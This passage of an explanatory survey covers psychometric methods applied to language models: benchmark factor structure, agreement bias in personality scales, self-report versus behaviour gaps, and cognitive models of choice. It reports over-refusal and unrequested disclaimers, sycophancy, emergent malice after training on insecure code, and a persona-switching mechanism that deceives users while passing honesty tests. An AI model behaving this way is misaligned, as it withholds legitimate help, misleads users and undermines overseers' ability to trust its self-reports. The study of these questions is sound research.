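The factors a study finds also depend on which language models are in its sample. Burnell and colleagues included models with and without instruction tuning. The tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), which helped to separate the two factors. This contrast would disappear in a sample where every model was tuned. The studies also used different rules for choosing the number of factors, and a sample of 29 models leaves a lot of room for chance.

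Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared different groups of models on the same four benchmarks. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first principal component explained 92% of the variance in scores. Among four released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear, it explained 64%. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend. But a general factor can weaken when new models are released, even if nothing inside the old ones changes.

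### Model size as a common cause

Differences in size could produce a general factor across language models, even though size is not an ability. Models range from under a billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, or weights, and larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.7 with size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.49 with each other. Factor analysis of many such benchmarks would find a strong general factor produced by size.

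Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the published factors largely reflect model size. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of size, and Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at 0.54 with size. Kearns then analysed 4,395 language models on 19 tasks, including sarcasm detection and keeping track of shuffled objects. Parallel analysis suggested five factors, the largest of which accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. Size explained 47% of the differences between models on that largest factor, which Kearns regards as an illusory capability, a proxy for scale.

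His own figures support a weaker conclusion. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell only to 0.48 when he removed the part of each score that size predicts. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in individual tasks, so size alone could make two tasks correlate at about 0.5 at most. Something else must also make the scores correlate. Parameter counts leave out the amount and quality of the training data, so some of the remaining correlation could still come from scale in a broader sense.

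The same difficulty affects other attempts to remove a confounder. *AGC-Bench* reports that its creativity factor remains after removing scores on a letter-string analogy test, and concludes that creativity is more than reasoning ability. But a single analogy test measures reasoning imperfectly, so removing its scores does not remove the part of reasoning ability that the test missed.

Kearns's remedy is the structured capabilities model, which gives size an explicit place:

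capabilities = w × log(size) + u

scores = L × capabilities + e

The weights w set how much each capability grows with size, and u is how far a language model's capabilities depart from what its size predicts, so two models of the same size can differ in capability. L contains the loadings, and e is again the error specific to each task, which means that models with the same capabilities can still get different scores.

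Scores have a ceiling at 100% and a floor at the level of guessing, so Kearns first converts each one to log((score − c) / (1 − score)), where c is the chance of guessing correctly, and then rescales it. The conversion inverts the curve of the three-parameter IRT model. On a two-option task, a rise from 90% to 95% then counts twice as much as one from 70% to 75%.

Kearns compared the result with an ordinary factor model of the same converted scores. The structured model had a slightly worse absolute fit, with a comparative fit index of 0.978 against 0.984, but did better on two criteria that penalise extra parameters. On one of these, the Akaike information criterion, it scored 218,743 against 222,038 (lower is better). Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance, so no single factor dominated any longer. The ordinary model gave almost the same split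 (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale broke up the dominant factor and including size contributed very little.

He also tested predictions on new tasks by hiding one task at a time and estimating capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to learn how it depended on those capabilities, then predicted the highest 20%. He compared the structured model with observational scaling laws, which used principal components as the capabilities, and with predictions from size alone. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the principal components and 3.56 for size. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Size alone did far worse than either, which is hard to explain if the estimated capabilities are just stand-ins for size.

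### How a general factor can arise without a general ability

Even if a general factor remained after researchers removed every effect of scale, a general mechanism might not be its cause. Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of *g*, or general intelligence. Psychometric *g* is a statistical regularity, the first principal component of scores on a set of tests, while psychological *g* is a single capacity that explains why the scores correlate. Two accounts of human intelligence accept psychometric *g* but deny that psychological *g* exists.

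The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed one of them in 1916. Applied to language models, his idea is that there are many small skills, say 100, and each model has or lacks each skill independently of the others, with the same probability for every skill. Each benchmark draws on 60 skills picked at random, and a model's score is the number of those 60 that it has. Any skill in one benchmark has a 60% chance of being in another, so two benchmarks share 36 skills on average. Their scores vary together only through these shared skills, so the average correlation is 36/60, or 0.6.

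The language models in this example have no general ability, but a researcher who saw only their scores would find strong evidence for a single factor. With ten such benchmarks and every correlation at 0.6, the first eigenvalue would be 6.4 and the other nine would be 0.4 each. Every benchmark would load at about 0.77 on the factor, which would explain 60% of the variance. A model's position on the factor would approximately reflect how many of the 100 skills it has. If each benchmark drew on 73 skills instead of 60, the average correlation would be 0.73, the figure that Ilić and Gignac found.

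The Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another account in 2006, the mutualism model, in which abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as they develop. Each ability x has a limit K that it would reach on its own, and growth in other abilities raises it further. If two abilities help each other to the same degree, m, they stop growing when

x₁ = K₁ + m x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m x₁

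Suppose m is 1/3 and a learner's own limits are 6 and 2. The abilities settle at 7.5 and 4.5, so the stronger ability raises the weaker one to more than double its own limit. Across many learners whose two limits are unrelated and equally variable, the final abilities correlate at 2m / (1 + m²), which is again 0.6. The equivalent in a language model would be that learning to program during training makes mathematics easier to learn, and vice versa.

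As these accounts show, very different arrangements produce the same correlations among final scores, so those correlations can't establish that language models have a general mechanism. Language models may still have one, and other evidence could distinguish between the explanations. If a researcher disabled one of Thomson's skills in a language model that had it, scores would fall slightly on about 60% of the benchmarks and stay the same on the rest, whereas damage to a single general mechanism should lower scores on all of them. If mutualism is right, abilities should correlate weakly early in training and more strongly later.

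### Differences between models and structure inside one

Factor analysis uses only the differences between respondents. If every language model used the same procedure for addition and carried it out equally well, that procedure would not contribute to any factor, however much each model relied on it. Burnell and colleagues found that three factors explain much of the variance among 29 models, and suggest that language models might therefore share a common cognitive structure. These factors describe how the models differ, so they cannot by themselves show what all the models have in common. A factor can also be dominated by model size, which varies between models but is not an operation that any of them carries out.

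The factor need not describe variation within a single language model either. Suppose one of the 156 models in the 2026 analysis took the same ten benchmarks a hundred times. Its scores would vary a little from run to run, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a run's score on one benchmark, such as mathematics, did not help predict its score on another, such as programming, factor analysis of those hundred runs would find no general factor, even though there is a very strong one across the population of models.

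In a test used by Haznitrama and colleagues, people and language models made errors for different reasons. They searched for tokens hidden in boxes and lost points for opening a box that could not contain one. The eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so most of their errors came from forgetting. The language models always had this record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder version with images, often because they named boxes that didn't exist or gave answers the program couldn't read. A factor based on this test would partly reflect memory in people, but in language models it would partly reflect the ability to read a grid.

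### Predicting scores on new tasks

A factor that predicts how a language model will do on a test it has not taken is useful even if the mechanism behind the correlations is unknown, and the evidence that factors can do this is fairly good. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) examined an incomplete table of scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks. The researchers hid some of the known scores, predicted them by assuming that a small number of dimensions underlies the whole table, and compared the predictions with the hidden scores. Two dimensions gave the smallest error. In the reported scores, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with the first dimension.

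Thomson's account also explains how past scores can predict a language model's performance on a new benchmark even if no general ability exists. A model that has most of the 100 skills will probably do well on any new benchmark that draws on 60 of them. Burnell and colleagues conclude that a few well-chosen tasks could replace dozens in a benchmark.

Predicting a model's score on a new test from its scores on old ones relies on the tests being similar. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten language models three tests adapted from neuropsychology and compared the results with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. The overall score on the new tests correlated with that average at 0.86. Scores on one part, in which the model picks the missing picture in a pattern, correlated with the average at only 0.09.

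## Personality and attitude scales given to language models

Personality and attitude questionnaires, unlike benchmarks and ability tests, have no correct answers. Researchers have given language models questionnaires on personality, appetite for risk, moral values, sexism and many other topics, and have published the scores as psychological profiles. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this work, recent models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Such scores may not mean the same thing for a model as they would for a person.

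### How a questionnaire measures a trait

On a typical questionnaire, respondents rate statements, called items, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The IPIP-NEO-300 has 300 items measuring the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A person's score for a trait is the average rating on its items. A single item is a poor measure, since someone may report worrying a lot only because a relative is ill. Such influences tend to cancel out over a trait's sixty items.

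The items for one trait should correlate across people. The one-factor model for benchmark scores applies here too, with an item in place of a benchmark and an added intercept, α:

answer = α + λξ + e

Here ξ is the person's trait, scaled so that the average is zero, λ is the item's loading, and α is the answer expected from a person with an average trait. Psychologists often use Cronbach's alpha to summarise how well the items agree. It rises with the average correlation between items, and values above 0.8 usually count as good.

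Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which is called acquiescence or agreement bias. Test designers therefore include reverse-scored items, for which agreement indicates less of the trait. On a neuroticism scale, for example, "I worry about things" is scored normally and "I keep my cool" is reverse-scored. Before averaging the ratings, the researcher subtracts each reverse-scored rating from 6, so that a 5 becomes a 1.

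Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, put this into a simple model. Leaving out random error, a respondent rates an ordinary item θ + b and a reverse-scored item 6 − θ + b, where θ is the trait on the 1-to-5 scale and b is the habit of choosing high or low numbers. Three respondents show what the habit does:

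| Respondent | θ | b | Rating of "I worry about things" | Rating of "I keep my cool" | Neuroticism from first item | Neuroticism from second item | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrier | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Habitual agreer | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Habitual disagreer | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The agreer looks as neurotic as the worrier on a scale with only items like the first. A hundred more such items would not help, because the agreer would rate them all 4. If respondents differ in this habit, the items also correlate strongly, and Cronbach's alpha is high. The agreer looks unusually calm on a scale with only items like the second. Using both kinds of item gives the correct score and also reveals the habit, because the average of the two ratings, minus 3, equals b.

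### What measurement invariance requires

Before comparing two groups' scores on a test, a researcher needs evidence of measurement invariance, which means that the test works the same way in both groups. The psychometrician William Meredith defined it in 1993 as the condition that respondents with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually check it in steps.

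The first step, configural invariance, requires the same factors in every group, with the same items belonging to each factor. If an item about parties reflects extraversion in one group and income in another, a total score that includes it doesn't measure the same thing in both.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. If an item's loading is 1 in one group and 0.5 in the other, the same difference in the trait changes the answer half as much in the second group.

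Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. Suppose the loadings match, but the intercept of every item is 3 in one group and 4 in the other. The second group will score a point higher on each item at every level of the trait, and a comparison of averages will show a difference in the trait that does not exist. If a whole group has a habit of agreeing with items, its intercepts on ordinary items will be raised in this way.

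Lin (2026) points out in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that the first two steps are not enough for comparing the average scores of people and language models. The comparison also requires scalar invariance or, for ratings in a few ordered categories, equal thresholds, meaning that answers move from one category to the next at the same level of the trait in both groups. Even full invariance would not prove that people and models produced their answers by the same process.

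### Human scales in language models

In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) looked for the same factors in people and language models. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people, and about 400 times to each of three OpenAI models. One questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, has ten items for each of six traits, including honesty-humility. The other measures four "dark" traits, such as sadistic cruelty.

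The intended six-factor model fitted people's HEXACO answers only moderately well. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it produced impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 the calculation did not reach a solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items on every run, which ruled out factor analysis. When the researchers let the data determine the factors, those from people's answers largely matched the intended traits. In GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items from different traits. If the models' tendency to agree with statements varied from run to run, it would produce such a factor, because all the reverse-scored items would shift together.

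Correlations between traits showed a problem that average scores would have hidden. In people, honesty-humility correlated negatively with all four dark traits, at between −0.33 and −0.57. The correlations for GPT-4 were also negative, at around −0.2, and on their own might have suggested that the questionnaires worked. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they were about +0.4, so runs that scored higher on honesty-humility also tended to score higher on the dark traits.

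Peereboom and colleagues treated each language model as a population and each run as a member of it. If a model is more like a single person, its runs may differ only by chance, and factor analysis would find no trait even if the model had one. They acknowledge this, but argue that the correlations between traits should still have matched theory in that case.

Meyer and colleagues instead treated each of 56 language models as one respondent. They gave them all the IPIP-NEO-300 and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. People who rated the ordinary neuroticism items high tended to rate the reverse-scored ones low, and the two averages (before any recoding) correlated at −0.82. Among the language models, the correlation was +0.68. The paper's statistical model attributes a share (1 + r) / 2 of the systematic variation between respondents to bias, where r is this correlation. For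 neuroticism, that share was 9% in people and 84% in language models. Across all five traits, it was 9–16% in people and 81–90% in language models.

Five models gave the same number for every item, but leaving them out did not change the sign of any correlation. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so a general tendency to please the user does not explain the bias well. The percentages describe differences between models, so a trait that all 56 had to the same degree would not affect them.

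Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of attitudes to risk, some of which were choices between gambles. A model can show a directional bias in these choices too, by preferring the option labelled B whatever the payoffs. Across all 29 measures, items agreed less when a larger proportion of them were reverse-scored, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people. Scales with few or no reverse-scored items had alphas between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced scales, the average correlation between items was about zero.

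More capable models had less bias. The researchers tested ten proprietary models in April and May 2026. These models had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. The bias may shrink as models improve, but ten models are too few for a firm conclusion.

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, which requires the models to reproduce how people's answers relate to one another. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had the models answer a 68-item survey as those employees. They scored the results on an index that combines the answers' distribution, correlations, factors and other properties. The best model scored 0.81, and the employees' own answers scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical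 model that copies the frequencies and correlations of other people's answers without processing any language, scored 0.82.

On a work engagement scale, the factor loadings of 10 of the 37 models matched the human loadings no better than they might have with the items shuffled. The models did better on some differences between groups. When the researchers changed only a simulated employee's role, the answers moved by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. A survey designer could therefore use simulated employees to get a rough idea of the direction of an effect, but could not rely on them to validate a scale.

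### Scores and behaviour

A score could still be useful without invariance if it predicted what a language model does. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested this on 17 models with scales of sexism, racism and morality. For sexism, they compared the scores with gender stereotypes in reference letters the models wrote for male and female candidates. For racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and measured whether white users got the more prosperous ones. For morality, they looked at which values the models supported when advising on everyday dilemmas.

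The scales passed some of the usual checks. Small changes in wording had little effect on the answers, although reversing the order of the options had much more. Scores on different scales also correlated with one another as theory predicts. But scores on none of the three scales matched the models' behaviour, and for sexism and racism some of the correlations with behaviour were negative. An evaluator who chose the model with the lowest racism score could therefore have chosen one that treated Black users worse than the other models did.

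Values questionnaires have a similar problem. In a study cited in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), the median rank correlation between models' answers to a values questionnaire and the values in the same models' free-text responses to situations was 0.04.

### Evidence for reliable and adjustable traits

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, obtained much better results by varying the character each model played. They combined 50 short biographies, five wordings of the instructions and five ways of presenting the options to simulate 1,250 respondents for each of 18 language models. Every simulated respondent completed two Big Five questionnaires from different traditions, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and a 44-item one, as well as tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity.

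For the best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two personality questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average. Correlations between different traits were about 0.5 lower, so the questionnaires distinguished the traits. Agreement bias is unlikely to explain these results, because the IPIP-NEO-300 has nearly equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-scored items, so the bias mostly cancels out. Instruction tuning raised the same-trait correlation for PaLM 62B from 0.05 to 0.87.

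The researchers then prompted models with adjectives such as "talkative" and "silent", adding qualifiers such as "very" to set each trait at one of nine levels. In eleven of the twelve models they tested this way, the level in the prompt correlated with the questionnaire score at 0.80 or more on average. They also had four models write social media posts under the same prompts and used separate software to rate the personality in the text. Questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

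This shows that a capable model can portray a described character consistently in a questionnaire and in a post, which helps developers who want to set a chatbot's manner. The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt determined both the score and the post, and the prompts ranged from extremely low to extremely high levels of each trait. Such a wide range raises correlations, and few samples of people include so many extreme personalities.

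The results are also compatible with those of Meyer and colleagues, who compared different models without assigning them characters. A questionnaire that distinguishes an anxious character from a calm one in the same model can still fail to distinguish the default personalities of two models.

### Scales written for language models

Some researchers have built questionnaires specifically for language models. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the Machine Personality Inventory and TRAIT as prominent examples. TRAIT has 8,000 items, each describing a situation for the model to respond to. Both questionnaires measure human traits such as the Big Five, so a poor match between their scores and behaviour might only mean that human traits are the wrong way to describe how language models differ.

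Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation. He wrote 300 items about things language models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. He derived five factors from the answers and named them responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Parallel analysis had suggested 19 factors, but he judged that many of these were small by-products of the method. The five factors reappeared when he split the data in half, and each had an alpha of at least 0.93.

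To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary requests. Three language models rated every response for the five qualities, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The people and the model judges agreed fairly well on how the 25 models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The 25 models' questionnaire scores correlated with the people's ratings at only 0.09. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain this low figure, since correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 were still possible despite the noise.

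People rated guardedness more reliably than any other quality, yet their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below the average model on guardedness in its own questionnaire answers, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, although with only 25 models the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The questionnaire score for verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

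Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at 0.18 with human ratings. A developer who used only language models to check the questionnaire would have thought this scale worked.

### Whether AI needs its own tests

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. Psychologists calibrated human tests on particular human populations, and the scores lose their meaning outside those populations unless someone validates the tests again.

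Sühr and colleagues also criticise studies that could hardly have produced a negative result. Average human scores on the Big Five often lie near the middle of the scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample. A language model that gives the same rating to every item also scores near the middle once researchers recode the reverse-scored items, so it can appear to have a typical human personality. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that language models lack personality, but researchers can test whether the human model of personality explains language models' answers as well as it explains people's.

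Other researchers share much of this criticism but disagree about what to do. Meyer and colleagues also want tests made for language models, but they credit human psychometrics with the methods that exposed the bias. One easy remedy they suggest, so far untested, is to reverse the rating scale for half the items. Contreras's results suggest that new items are not enough, because his questionnaire was about the behaviour of language models and still failed to predict it. Serapio-García and colleagues disagree most directly with the criticism. They used human tests and concluded that some models' scores were valid under particular prompts.

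Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, proposes adapting human constructs into "computational analogs", which would keep a construct's role in a theory and drop whatever depends on being human. Anxiety, for instance, involves a body under threat and a self that persists over time, and nobody has established that language models have either. Lin also counts a test as valid only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in it cause changes in the score. To apply this condition, a researcher has to decide which system the attribute belongs to.

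### What bears the trait

A trait score could describe the network's weights, the assistant character that users normally talk to, or a character described in a prompt. Suppose a language model scores 2 on neuroticism by default and 4.5 when a prompt tells it to answer as an anxious student. The weights are the same both times, so if the trait belongs to them, the questionnaire is very unreliable. If the trait belongs to the character, the scores describe two different respondents and do not conflict.

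*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, develops the view that the assistant is a character. They do not claim that the idea is new. They argue that a network has to model the people and fictional characters in its training text to predict what they will write. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves.

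Marks and colleagues support this with surprising effects of training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that a character who secretly inserts vulnerabilities is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the network's version of the Assistant more malicious in general. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code, presumably because following such a request is weak evidence about a character's motives. In a more formal version of the idea, personas are latent concepts in a Bayesian model.

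On this account, a questionnaire answer is something a character says. A character in a novel may call himself cautious and then behave recklessly, and a reader would judge his caution by what he does. Contreras suggests that later training may create such a gap by giving a model a consistent way of describing itself without making its behaviour match. The scores that Serapio-García and colleagues obtained from their 1,250 simulated respondents would belong to 50 characters, one for each biography, and would show how well a network can portray them rather than what the Assistant is like.

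Some response habits may come from the network rather than the Assistant character it portrays. Marks and colleagues describe asking Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its written reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. They attribute this to the network portraying the Assistant badly, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. If agreement bias has a similar origin, a scale without reverse-scored items would count a fault in the portrayal as a trait of the character. Researchers could look for the source of the bias in the network's activations, where they can also trace correlations among scales.

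Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The possibilities range from a network that only simulates characters and has no goals of its own to one that plays the Assistant to achieve its own goals. In one experiment, they wrote the start of a user's message announcing a coin flip that would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and a harmful one, and had the network continue the message. It chose the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Before later training, the network had no such preference on average over many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Marks and colleagues note that this could mean that the network itself has preferences, or that the Assistant's traits leak into other characters.

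They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which the network has a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose training rewards a network for answering questions well, but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to answer most questions as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and to switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob is being honest when he says he doesn't know, and Alice never has to lie. Both could deserve high scores on an honesty questionnaire, even though the system as a whole deceives its users.

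## Cognitive models of how a system chooses and learns

A cognitive model, such as the look-ahead procedure for the delivery van, describes how a system arrives at its answers, whereas a personality score only summarises them. Researchers have fitted cognitive models to language models' choices about what to tell someone about a bad cake, which slot machine to play next, and which gambles to accept. Psychologists and economists developed these cognitive models for people and gave the parameters names such as "learning rate" and "loss aversion". Researchers need to make several checks before applying those names to a language model.

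### Fitting a process to choices

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) explains how to model behaviour with the example of a player who chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. Machine A pays one point on 80% of plays and machine B on 20%, but the player does not know these odds.

The researcher first writes down a process. In a common one, the player keeps an estimate, Q, of each machine's value and corrects it after each play:

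new Q = Q + α(reward − Q)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far a single outcome moves the estimate. If Q is 0.5 and the machine pays 1, Q rises to 0.55 when α is 0.1 and to 0.75 when α is 0.5.

A second equation turns the estimates into choices:

P(A) = σ(β(Q_A − Q_B))

Here σ is the logistic function from item response theory, and β is the choice consistency, also called the inverse temperature. A player with β = 0 chooses at random, and a player with a very high β almost always picks the machine with the higher estimate. If A's estimate is 0.2 higher, the chance of choosing A is 55% when β is 1 and 88% when β is 10. With more than two options, the chance of choosing each is proportional to e^(β × value), which is the softmax rule.

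To fit the parameters, a computer tries many pairs of values for α and β. For each pair, it multiplies the probabilities of all the choices the player made. The pair with the highest product fits best.

Researchers can find best-fitting parameters even for a wrong process, so they have to compare the process they favour with rivals. One rival here is win-stay, lose-shift, in which the player repeats a choice that was rewarded and otherwise switches. If a machine rewards the player many times in a row and then fails once, a player who follows win-stay, lose-shift will leave it, while a slow learner will stay. Wilson and Collins insist that rivals should have a real chance of being right, and that researchers should put as much effort into fitting them as into fitting the favoured process.

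Researchers often compare processes using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is k ln(n) − 2 ln(L), where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices and L is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to those choices. Like the Akaike criterion that Kearns used, the BIC penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better. With 200 choices, adding a parameter lowers the BIC only if it raises ln(L) by more than about 2.65.

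Even when a model has the right process, different parameters can make nearly the same predictions. For example, one learner might have α = 0.1 and β = 10, and another α = 0.5 and β = 2, with all estimates starting at zero. After one win on A, both have a 73% chance of playing A again, because only the product of α and β matters at that point, so a very short experiment could not distinguish them. After five wins in a row on A, the chances are 98% for the first learner and 87% for the second.

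Researchers can find such problems with a parameter recovery test, which resembles the tests of measurement layouts on synthetic agents. As *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* describes it, they simulate choices with parameters estimated from real participants, refit the model, and compare the new estimates with the original ones. *How the self-concept structures social role learning*, a study of people, simulated 200 datasets and found a correlation of 0.948 between the true and recovered learning rates. It also simulated data from each rival process, and its comparison correctly identified the process that had produced the data. Tests like these show that an experiment could reveal the parameters if one of the processes were right, but they don't show whether any of them is.

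Finally, as with measurement layouts, the researcher can test the fitted model's predictions on held-out data.

### What to say about a bad cake

If a friend asks about a terrible cake, an honest answer may hurt and a kind one may mislead. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, proposed that people weigh three goals when they choose what to say:

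utility = ω_inf × informativeness + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pre × appearance

A utility is a number assigned to each option, and the differences between these numbers predict choices. The weights, ω, set how much each goal matters to the speaker. Informativeness is the natural logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer the speaker's true opinion. Kindness is the rating the listener will expect after hearing the phrase.

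A further parameter, φ, describes the balance the speaker wants to project, from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only informative). Appearance is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will attribute this balance to the speaker. The original model also subtracts a small penalty for longer phrases.

Suppose the cake deserves one star out of five and the speaker wants to seem both honest and kind. The table uses invented probabilities for three possible answers, and weights of 0.3 for informativeness, 0.2 for kindness and 0.5 for appearance.

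| Answer | Chance that listener infers one star | Stars that listener expects | Chance that listener infers the intended balance | Utility | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.05 | −1.32 | 2% |
| "It was not amazing" | 0.30 | 2.2 | 0.50 | −0.27 | 96% |
| "It was amazing" | 0.02 | 4.6 | 0.10 | −1.40 | 2% |

The utility of "not amazing" is 0.3 × ln(0.30) + 0.2 × 2.2 + 0.5 × ln(0.50), or −0.27. The last column applies the softmax rule with a choice consistency of 3.5. The speaker is most likely to choose the indirect answer because it is somewhat informative and somewhat kind, and because it suggests that the speaker cares about both. The speaker would say "terrible" 83% of the time with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and "amazing" 99% of the time with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

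Yoon and colleagues compared this model with versions that had only some of the three goals, and the full model predicted people's choices best. People who had to be both informative and kind used more indirect phrases to describe bad work.

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted the same model to language models. They described a cake, poem or presentation and the speaker's true opinion of it in stars, then offered eight phrases: "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" and their negations. Separately, they asked each language model whether each phrase was true of each rating. Without this step, they might have mistaken an unusual use of the word "good" for an unusual goal.

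The first part of the study covered models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no, low and medium reasoning. Murthy and colleagues fitted the parameters to 80% of the data and predicted the rest. The predictions had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn parameters, which means typical errors of about 17 and 24 percentage points in the probability of a phrase.

The fitted parameters therefore contain information about the choices. But the random baseline used the same equations and word meanings, so the test only compares fitted parameters with random ones within a single model. Murthy and colleagues report no comparison with a rival model, such as one without the appearance goal, and no parameter recovery test.

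### How prompts and training change the weights

The human baseline came from the people in the original experiment. Their fitted φ was 0.49 when they were trying to be informative, 0.37 when trying to be kind, and 0.36 when trying to be both. The weight on appearance was 0.62, 0.44 and 0.54 respectively.

Murthy and colleagues gave the language models the same three goals through prompts. The models' parameters moved in the same direction in all three families, and further than people's did. φ and the weight on informativeness rose when a prompt asked for accurate feedback and fell when it asked the model to make someone feel good. When a prompt asked for both, φ moved from a default that strongly favoured information towards a more even balance. These shifts are evidence for the construct validity of the parameters that moved as expected, although the prompts described the goals in almost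 the same terms as the cognitive model.

The "feel good" prompt also raised the weight on appearance, while the weight on kindness was low. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this combination for sycophancy, in which a speaker seems kind without giving the listener much of value.

A simpler possibility is that the data hardly distinguish the two goals. Neither kindness nor appearance depends on how good the cake really is, and a speaker who wants to seem purely kind will favour the same praise as one who is kind. Suppose a speaker gives a weight of 0.8 to appearance instead of kindness, φ is 0, and the listener infers pure kindness with probability 0.7 after "amazing", 0.2 after "not amazing" and 0.01 after "terrible". This speaker says "amazing" 97% of the time, compared with 99% for the speaker who gave kindness a weight of 0.8. A recovery test would show how well the experiment can separate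 such speakers. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the model's complexity may make it difficult to infer its parameters robustly.

The effect of reasoning is also uncertain. Models with low or medium reasoning had a φ more than 0.2 higher than models without it. But this comparison was between different products, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet without reasoning and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with it, so something other than reasoning may have caused the difference. When the same product was used with low and medium reasoning, φ did not differ significantly.

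In the second part of the study, Murthy and colleagues used preference training on language models, which teaches a model to produce responses like those that a person or another AI system has preferred. They trained eight configurations, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two sets of preferences and two training algorithms. The UltraFeedback set emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF set emphasises being helpful and harmless. The team fitted the cognitive model at regular points during training.

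The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on informativeness and HH-RLHF to a higher weight on kindness, as expected from their contents. But the starting model seemed to matter more. Qwen kept a higher weight on informativeness and a lower one on appearance than Llama, whichever preferences and algorithm the researchers used. Two starting models are too few to show which feature of their earlier training caused the difference. Before preference training, all eight configurations also went through ordinary training on the preferred responses, which may have reduced the differences between them.

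### Learning from rewards

When a language model plays slot machines, researchers usually list the earlier plays and payouts in the prompt and ask for the next choice. The model's weights do not change during the game, so any learning must come from the prompt. The learning rate in these studies describes how the model's choices respond to that record, and is unrelated to the training setting of the same name.

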